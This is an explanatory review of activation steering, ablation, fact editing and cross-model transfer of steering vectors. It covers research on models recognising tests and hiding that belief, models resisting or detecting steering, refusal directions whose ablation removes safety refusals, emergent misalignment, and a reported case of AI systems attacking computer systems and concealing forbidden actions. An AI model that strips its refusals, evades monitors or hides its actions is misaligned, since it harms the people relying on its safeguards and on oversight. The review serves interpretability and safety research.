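Model size made little difference to how well function vectors worked. Task vectors worked more consistently in large models, and reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion weights. The models also differed in training data and design, so size may not explain the pattern. Da Silva and colleagues compared many architectural features and found none that explained which models responded badly.

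They also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. DoLa isn't steering in the usual sense, because it changes the output probabilities instead of the activations, but it is a fixed method based on a theory of how models store facts. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for a model from the first Llama family, which DoLa's developers had used. Of the nine other models, only one Pythia model improved on the same measure, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 fell from 44% to 39%. Correct and incorrect answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish them.

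Studies may disagree about the effect of model size partly because they steered different behaviours. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes earlier evidence that success often depends more on the dataset used to build the vector than on the model. It finds that steering works better when the two sets of activations are clearly separated. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tests 50 behaviours and finds that success varies greatly between kinds of behaviour, but reports that measures of separation don't predict it. If the behaviour matters this much, refusal could get harder to steer in larger models even if personality traits don't.

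### The narrowing range in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, gives the most direct warning about larger models. Its author had Claude run an experiment on several sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon) while a vector pushed them towards "owl". The vector was the difference in activations between the last words of two sentences, one calling the caracara an owl and the other a hawk.

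The author increased the steering strength and tracked how often the answers mentioned owls and how well the model did on five simple Python problems. Steering was useful only at strengths high enough to make a model say "owl" but low enough that its code still worked. This range was narrower in larger models. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength worked on them. The author then tested the three smaller models on a geography question and a question about planets, and again found a narrower range in the larger of them.

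The post also compares weak steering to an intrusive thought that a person can ignore, and strong steering to a delusion that makes the person less capable. As models get better at ignoring weak steering, the author expects the range of useful strengths between the two to disappear. The author thinks this could happen quickly, because models went from first showing signs of recognising tests to doing so often enough to disrupt safety evaluations in about a year and a half. That pace is a reason to check soon, but it is weak evidence of how fast steering itself will fail.

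Readers replied that the experiment used one of the simplest forms of steering, and suggested trying more layers and a wider range of questions. One thought that larger models might represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so adding a vector would push the activations into regions the model doesn't normally use. Another had tried a different method, based on the structure of the weights, on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear limit.

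The author accepted that better methods might work, but pointed out that a safety plan based on steering would then depend on researchers continuing to find them. The old method would then not be repeatable, even if a newer form of steering worked.

A well-known fact may also be unusually hard to steer. The author's best guess was that this explained why steering had been so difficult overall, since large models may recall facts through many layers that back one another up. The author was more worried by the trend with model size, which appeared on all three questions.

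Other experiments give some reason to doubt that trend. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) steered models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions. Averaged over six strengths, the success rate fell only slightly, from 24.2% in the version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights to 21.2% in the version with 32 billion. The blog post's vector also came from a single pair of sentences, and in Hao and colleagues' tests, vectors from one example did about twice as much damage to the larger model's MMLU score. A noisy vector could therefore have narrowed the range in the larger Gemma models. Rerunning the blog post's experiment with vectors averaged over a hundred pairs would help to show whether noise or model size was responsible.

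### Models that correct for an edit while it runs

A network can partly compensate for an edit without further training through self-repair, in which later layers make up for an ablated component. Suppose two attention layers add 3 and 1 to the score of the right answer. Deleting the first should cut the total from 4 to 1. If the second layer then adds 2.5, the total falls only to 2.5, and the deleted layer looks less important than it was.

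Thomas McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the "Hydra effect" in 2023. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found it in models of several sizes, although it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

Some of this compensation occurs because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so removing one part makes the rest larger. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the first entry, the stream becomes (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second entry grows from 0.8 to 1 without any layer changing its output in response to the ablation.

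Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction at every layer, which stops later layers from restoring it, but those layers may still produce the behaviour through other directions. When a steering vector is added at one layer, all the later layers can counteract it.

Models can also recover visibly in the text they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain practical subjects while boosting an SAE latent for something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering vector was active throughout, and the second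 attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and did better on the last attempt in 3.8%. The four other models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, each restarted and did better in less than 1% of their steered answers. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. The vector's position could also be a cause. They added it 41% of the way through the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 48–62% of the way through the others. That left 47 layers after the vector in the largest model and 13 in the Llama with 8 billion weights, so the larger model had more layers left in which to recover.

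McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model has to detect the vector to restart. They gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginning of a steered answer and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore make the model restart, and the vector mostly makes restarts rarer and less successful.

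It is harder to explain how the model then stays on topic. When it had to continue an answer under steering, its continuation averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something in the model's internal state.

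These recoveries may matter little for the edits developers usually want. An answer steered to be short or polite still answers the question, so the model has no obvious mistake to correct. Steering against a belief or a safety-related behaviour might be different, and McKenzie and colleagues list it as untested. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the true rate of recovery could be higher than 3.8%.

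The recovery rate can also be changed. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop whenever it noticed itself drifting raised successful recoveries to 14.8%, while ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered them to 2.8%. A developer could perhaps protect one edit by adding a second that suppresses self-correction.

### Training a model to notice steering

A model might behave differently if it can tell that someone is steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite a 2025 test in which production Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably. They fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a vector was present and which concept it represented, then tested them on 121 concepts left out of training.

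Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5% and named the concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms on ordinary inputs. In both families tested at two sizes, the larger model detected more vectors after training. Detection rose from 85.5% to 95.5% between the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5, and from 43.3% to 86.9% between the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.

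Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. On the factual questions, all five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. At high vector strengths, the models often produced nonsense before this training, but afterward they stayed fluent and gave the answer the vector steered them toward.

The training badly damaged the models, which may explain some of this. The score of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, the larger Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training. So these results don't rule out that a model that learned to detect steering without such damage could also learn to resist it.

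The detectors worked well on vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in training, but caught at most 9% of vectors from three methods that produced quite different directions. A developer could probably avoid such a detector by building the vector with a different method.

### Steering in frontier models

The largest model in the tests so far has 72 billion weights. Outsiders can't edit the activations of the strongest closed models, so evidence about those comes mainly from the companies that build them. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its commercial model in which it had boosted a single latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies, but an effect this crude has little practical use.

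Anthropic put steering to more practical use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, outside evaluators had trouble testing the model's alignment because it recognised many of their scenarios as tests. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore steered the model to reduce this awareness during its evaluations, to better estimate how it would act if it thought the situation was real.

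Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the work as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), which explains why the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards solving immediate safety problems. In a talk the day after the paper was published, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the work first among the case studies that had influenced this change. Approval from a competing company is some evidence in the work's favour, but it isn't a replication, and DeepMind's researchers had no access to the model's activations.

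Steering is easier to use in an evaluation than in a product, because the vector has to work only during the test. But misbehaviour under steering is hard to interpret, because the vector may have caused it. Cao and colleagues found that some vectors made models more willing to help with harmful requests on unrelated subjects, so an evaluator needs to compare the results with those from other vectors of the same strength.

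Billa cites a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that they affected its behaviour. This is good evidence that linear directions still exist in frontier models, but it doesn't show whether steering along them gets weaker with size. That would require the same experiment on models of several sizes from one family.

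Steering could be easier to repeat on each new model if the vectors were simpler to obtain. Each neuron (a unit in an MLP component) adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used these vectors directly, without training an SAE or collecting labelled examples. In open models, the vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Because the vectors come from pretraining, people choose only which neurons to use, and a Claude agent can help with that.

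Recent work on frontier models has also focused more on reading activations than on changing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description. The pair is trained with reinforcement learning to rebuild activations accurately. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

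On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team set out its new priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring models for misaligned reasoning they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

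Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch fewer issues. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

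Lindsey bases these priorities on what developers need to find out about their models, so they aren't evidence that steering fails in large models. Monitoring also avoids the problem in the Gemma 3 experiment, where a vector strong enough to work could make the model incoherent. But a monitor, like a steering vector, depends on one model's activations, so developers will have to test it again, and perhaps rebuild it, whenever they train a new model.

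## Carrying an edit to a different model

If an edit from one model also worked in another, a developer could skip some of the work of finding prompts, a layer and a strength again for every new model. Distillation can pass on a steered behaviour through training text, but portability in the strict sense means moving the edit itself. This is easiest between versions of the same model, because fine-tuning doesn't change the width of the residual stream and a developer can add the old vector to the new version as it is.

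### Between versions of one model

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights, added a steering vector after each layer, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning so that the model solved more mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors raised the average score on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as high as the 43.8% from training all the weights.

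They then swapped vectors among base models, versions tuned to follow instructions, and versions specialised for mathematics. The table gives the gain from borrowed vectors as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. A negative number means the borrowed vectors made the receiving model perform worse.

| Model receiving the vectors | From the base version | From the instruct version | From the maths version |
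|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.74 | – | – |

Vectors gave an average of 0.37 of the full gain over the 14 swaps, so Sinii and colleagues seem generous in concluding that fine-tuning largely preserves these directions. But vectors moved from a base model to its instruct version gave 0.55 to 0.94 of the full gain, compared with only 0.28 to 0.38 from instruct to base. This helps developers, who usually turn base models into instruct models.

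Some of what carried over may be superficial. A single vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. Two models could share a habit like this even if they reason differently.

A steering method can also fail on a closely related model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar (2026) steered models along a direction for cognitive biases, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving the strength from +5 to −5 steadily raised the share of tempting answers from 31% to 69%. They applied the same protocol to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same design that DeepSeek trained on step-by-step reasoning. The share fluctuated without a steady trend at the four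 layers they tried, varying by 5 percentage points at layer 31, for example. A classifier could still detect the bias from this model's activations, even though steering had no steady effect.

Liu and Sreedhar draw a narrow conclusion because they didn't adjust the steering strengths for the second model. In some of their follow-up tests, the steering hardly changed the model's predictions, which suggests that it may have been too weak.

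*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that a test at one strength can be misleading even when the model stays the same. Pinto steered models as chatbots and then as agents that use tools, and divided the effect on the agent by the effect on the chatbot. In all five cases where this ratio could be scored, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached half of its full effect at 62% of the strength it needed as a chatbot.

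Even models fine-tuned from the same base model may not share a direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause, and reports that ablating a direction from one misaligned model also reduced misalignment in others. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning data in that work were all similar, with users asking for advice. It tests a version of Olmo-3.1-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but ablating the direction from another version, fine-tuned on insecure code, made it behave worse. Whether a direction transfers evidently depends on what each model learned in fine-tuning, as well as on the base model.

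### Fitting a map between two models

Between unrelated models, adding the old vector directly is unlikely to work, since the coordinates of one residual stream mean nothing in another. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) gives a clear example. Emotion vectors from Ministral-3, a model that takes images as well as text, had almost no similarity to the vectors for the same emotions in other models. The usual solution is to fit a map between the two streams:

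1. Run the same prompts through models A and B, and record each model's activation at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract each model's average activation from its own activations.
3. Find the matrix W that best predicts B's activations from A's.
4. Multiply the direction found in A by W, and rescale the result to the strength wanted in B.

The third step is usually ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

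W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is one of A's activations, and the matching row of Y is B's activation on the same prompt. The λ term penalises large entries in W so that the map doesn't fit noise.

Suppose A's stream holds two numbers and B's holds three. B stores A's first number in its second place and A's second number in its first, and uses its third place for something else. Given varied enough prompts, the regression finds a W with rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A direction (0.6, 0.8) in A then becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) in B. The regression requires no labels on the prompts and no information about what the direction means.

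In the emotion study, a map fitted on pictures of neutral faces raised the cosine similarity between the carried vectors and the receiving model's own vectors to 0.64–0.72, and steering worked again. A map fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs also restored steering. Vectors derived from text and carried through the image maps reached a similarity of only 0.18–0.29 but still steered towards the right emotions. A carried vector may therefore work even if it is quite different from the one a developer would find in the new model.

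Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of smaller and larger models of the same family. They tested the maps by running text through the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and finishing the computation in the other. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter one gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

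They also took vectors that make a model answer in another language and transferred them between the two Gemma models. Depending on the language, the transfer succeeded either almost completely or hardly at all. When the target model is larger, a linear map from the narrower stream reaches only some of the directions in the wider one, and it can't supply a concept that only the larger model represents.

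The maps saved more work in training sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues carried a dictionary of latents from a small Pythia model to a larger one and used it as the starting point for training the larger model's dictionary. That dictionary reached a given accuracy with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation needed to make the map.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a shared dictionary instead of a linear map. The dictionary comes from a crosscoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns latents for two models at once, so each shared latent has one direction in each model. To carry a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen, the method finds the shared latents closest to the vector in Llama and combines their Qwen directions. The steered Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. According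 to a critic, the test had no random vectors for comparison, and the critic's own results show why that comparison matters.

### Refusal across 100 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026). They took 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and fitted a map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. In each source model they computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They used the map to carry this direction to the target model, added it at one layer, and counted how many harmless requests the target then refused.

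They report recovery, the carried direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own direction:

R = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_own − E_none)

If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but its own direction makes it refuse 80% of them and the carried direction makes it refuse 40%, recovery is 50%. The test excludes Mistral-7B as a target because it seldom refused even harmful requests, which leaves 100 pairs.

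| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery of refusal steering |
|---|---|
| 600 school mathematics problems | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas | 54% |
| The ordinary questions, plus 512 harmful and harmless requests from other collections | 88% |
| The ordinary questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions, and random directions from the source carried through the map, recovered at most 1%. The carried direction recovered 102%, with a margin of error from 99% to 107%, so it was not clearly better than the target's own direction.

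In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while applying a direction carried over from a Qwen model a tenth its size. When the map between the models was fitted only on ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual. When the map's data also included harmful and harmless requests, it replied "I can't help with that information", the same reply that Llama's own direction produced.

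When the data used to fit the map included those requests, model size and family made little difference to how well refusal transferred. Transfer from a Llama with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion had 101% recovery, and transfer in the other direction had 96%. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by A. Agarwal that found worse transfer below about 1.7 billion weights, but recovery was 97% and 102% for their own two smallest targets. When the data contained only ordinary questions, recovery depended heavily on the target, ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

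The researchers chose each target's steering strength using its own direction, which a developer relying on a carried direction wouldn't have. Pinto's results suggest this could matter. However, in one run the researchers also compared the effects over the full range of strengths and found 95% recovery with the added requests and 67% without them.

Ablation was harder to carry over to the other model. It removes a direction at every layer, so a direction mapped at one layer also has to fit the others. Recovery was 71% with ordinary questions and 82% with the added requests. Fitting a separate map for every layer raised recovery to 101% of the effect of the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

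### What the map's prompts have to cover

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how well the prompts used to fit the map cover the direction. Suppose only A's first number varied across the prompts in the two-number example. The regression would have no data on how B changes with A's second number, so the second row of W would stay at zero. The direction (0.6, 0.8) would then map to (0, 0.6, 0), or (0, 1, 0) after rescaling, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the correct answer, (0.8, 0.6, 0).

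Their coverage score measures this gap without running model B:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Here δ is the direction in A. Multiplying by S keeps almost all of any part of δ along which the prompts vary a lot, and removes any part along which they don't vary. In the example, with a very small λ, S keeps the first entry and deletes the second. The score is the length of (0.6, 0) divided by the length of (0.6, 0.8), or 0.6/1 = 0.6. Adding a few prompts that differ in the second entry would bring the score close to 1. Presumably 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough because they differ in exactly what the refusal direction measures.

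They also prove that the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

on average over noise, provided that the two models correspond linearly on these prompts. The number κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. In the example it is exactly 1, and the bound gives 0.8, the sine of the angle whose cosine is 0.6.

Across all the maps, refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But among pairs of models that all used the ordinary-question map, coverage didn't predict which pairs did better. A developer can therefore use coverage to tell that a map needs more varied prompts, but not to pick the best model to borrow from. To pick a source model, the researchers patched translated activations into the target and measured how much its predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed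 them least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best possible choice.

Coverage depends on the form of the text as well as its subject. Armstrong and colleagues also carried over a direction that picks the correct answer to multiple-choice science questions. The ordinary prompts used to fit the map already included 600 questions from the same dataset, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain in accuracy. The direction is used on a question followed by a possible answer, and those prompts contained only the questions. Adding possible answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets, without marking which were correct, raised recovery to 88%.

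The same account explains why earlier maps failed when researchers fitted them on one subject area and used them in another. Maps fitted on a single area explained 48% of the variation in activations on new prompts from that area, but in the other eight areas they did worse than guessing the average activation. One map fitted on all nine areas did about as well in each area as the map specialised for it. The account also fits the earlier success of *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025), which used maps fitted on each task's own data to carry vectors for refusal and for removing hidden backdoors between models with up to 3 billion weights.

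### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction can also serve as a probe, which needs a different translation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, map a steering vector forward from A to B. To carry a probe, they use the reverse map, which converts B's activation h into A's space, where A's probe w can be applied. If M is the matrix of the reverse map, then w · (Mh) = (Mᵀw) · h, so Mᵀw is the equivalent probe in B.

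Suppose B represents everything as A does, except that its first number is ten times as large. A's steering vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.8) in B, because the same change to the first number is ten times as large there. A's probe (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.06, 0.8), because its first weight now multiplies a number ten times as large. Converting the probe as if it were a steering vector would make its first weight 6 instead of 0.06, which is 100 times too large.

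One study fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using 12,800 neutral texts, and used the maps to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while the carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the targets' own probes were close to perfect, which left little room for probe scores to differ. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in only 9 of the 12 comparisons.

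The maps predicted activations less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones, so poor coverage of those subjects in the fitting data may account for some of the lost steering. Adding a few texts on the subject to that data, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would easily test this. In both studies, a steering vector carried over by a map fitted only on ordinary text kept some but not all of its effect.

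### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a more discouraging result. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families, each with 1 to 3 billion weights, on insecure code. The models then put code into answers to ordinary questions, and Syed counted how many of 115 answers contained it. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 answers, depending on the model. Subtracting random directions of the same length did almost nothing in three of the models.

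Directions carried from other models also reduced the count, by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs, but this time random or orthogonal directions of the same length did about as well. The largest of these reductions came from a Qwen direction, which lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33. Without the random and orthogonal controls, the experiment would have looked like a successful transfer.

Syed suggests that the target models were simply sensitive to disturbance, but that doesn't explain why random directions had so little effect in the tests of each model's own direction. One possible reason is that the carried vectors were longer. Syed gave each random vector the same length as the vector it was compared with, so the carried vectors' random counterparts would also have been longer and disturbed the model more.

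Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed's result as part of the mixed evidence they set out to clarify, but they use coverage to explain why some maps failed across subject areas. Coverage could also explain why the directions Syed carried over were inaccurate, but not why random directions worked.

What the researchers measured may be part of the answer. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from adding unwanted code, but few would make it politely refuse to name three jobs. In Armstrong and colleagues' main test, the edit had to produce an unusual behaviour, which makes the test more convincing than one where the edit only has to remove a behaviour.

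Directions can have this problem even in the models they came from. *CogBias* (2026) tested such directions for four families of cognitive bias and found none that reduced bias significantly more than an orthogonal direction did. Any large enough push lowered the bias scores. Liu and Sreedhar's result in Llama is harder to explain this way, because opposite pushes had opposite effects.

### Other architectures

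The language models discussed so far write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a response made of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the whole text at each step. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) applied the usual method to one such model, LLaDA-8B, finding a refusal direction by difference of means and ablating it at every layer and step. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 0%. A direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa.

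They then ablated LLaDA's direction in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, and saw no measurable change. They conclude that these representations depend on the architecture. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only one transfer, from LLaDA to Llama, and don't describe fitting a map between the two models' representations. An untranslated direction would probably also have failed between two ordinary models from different families. There is better evidence that the procedure is repeatable, since it was developed for one architecture and worked on another with few changes.

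Fact editing needs more rebuilding. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, according to *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026). Such a model replaces the single MLP component in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

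v = g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + …

where u is the input, E₁(u) is the first expert's output and g₁ is the weight the router gives it. ROME and MEMIT assume a single matrix that turns a key into a value, and here there are many, each with its own keys.

Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.75, and the new fact requires the layer's output to change by 3. An edit to that expert alone has to change the expert's output by 4. If rewording the question lowers the weight to 0.5, the same edit changes the layer's output by only 2, and if the router picks other experts, the edit has no effect.

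Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoEEdit* that editing one layer also changes the input to the routers in later layers, which may then choose different experts for text unrelated to the edit. Updating every expert at once also takes a lot of computation. With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 entries, the exact solution would require inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows and columns.

Gu and colleagues' editor extends AlphaEdit's null-space idea to each expert separately. It keeps each expert's output nearly unchanged on a set of preserved prompts, so later routers receive the same input on those prompts and select the same experts. It then solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed. Gu and colleagues report that their editor clearly beat existing editors adapted to mixtures of experts on both CounterFact and zsRE. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts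 LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* also works through the experts one at a time and uses AlphaEdit's projection.

Both methods may share AlphaEdit's fragility under fine-tuning. Later training could also make the model lose an edited fact by causing the router to send the question to unedited experts. Steering and ablation should need less rebuilding because a mixture of experts still has a residual stream, but changing that stream could also change which experts the router picks.

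State-space models are further from the transformer because they replace attention with a fixed-size memory carried from token to token. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau showed in 2024 that rank-one edits like ROME's can insert facts into Mamba, one of the best-known state-space models. They had to work out again which matrices to edit, so they too reused a procedure and did not transfer an edit from another model.

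### The same edit or a new one

Whether an edit has survived the move to a new model depends on how much of the new direction comes from the old model. If a developer runs the same prompts through the new model and takes a new difference of means, only the prompts and the method carry over. A developer can instead map the old vector into the new model's representation space, but the map itself can determine much of the resulting direction.

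If a map fits its harmful and harmless requests perfectly, it converts the difference between model A's average activations on those requests into the same difference for model B. A developer would get exactly that direction by rebuilding it in B, so Armstrong and colleagues' near-perfect recovery is hard to tell apart from rebuilding. The recovery still shows that the two models' activations correspond in a simple way, because the source direction came from different requests than those used to fit the map. The 54% recovery with ordinary questions is clearer evidence that something specific to refusal carried over, because that map wasn't fitted to a set of harmful requests.

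For refusal, the transfer saves little work. When the researchers rebuilt the direction in each target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, it recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the transferred direction in the same runs. The map didn't use the requests' labels, but someone still had to choose 16 of each kind, and that is all the information needed to build a refusal direction.

Carrying a tool to another model helps more when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe carried with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target model from 10 labelled reviews. With 256 reviews, the advantage was gone. The carried direction for correct science answers was about as useful as 25 labelled questions. These tools only read the target's activations, and the researchers didn't test them for steering. Sinii and colleagues' vectors may be a better example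 of an edit worth carrying over, because recreating them requires another reinforcement learning run.

All these transfers involved directions rather than fact edits. A map between residual streams could carry only half of a fact edit. ROME's new value is a vector in the stream, but its key lies inside an MLP component, where the map doesn't apply. Only the sentence stating the new fact moves easily to any model. A developer would have to recompute the key in the new model, and by then could just as easily rerun the whole editor.

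## Edits compared with training and prompting

Hand-built features went out of use because a learned method did the same job better. A developer who wants a model to flatter less or to state a new fact can also write an instruction or train the model, so edits compete with both. In early 2025, prompting and training beat most kinds of steering by a wide margin. Steering has since caught up on some tasks, mainly because researchers now learn the vectors through training. Ordinary fine-tuning seemed to be a weak way to change facts for years, partly because researchers had run it in an unusual way.

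### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The concepts came from published labels of SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the training data were 72 answers that included it, written by another language model, and 72 ordinary answers.

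Each steered model then answered everyday instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combines the three in a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, and so does one that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions and scored the method on five others.

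| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

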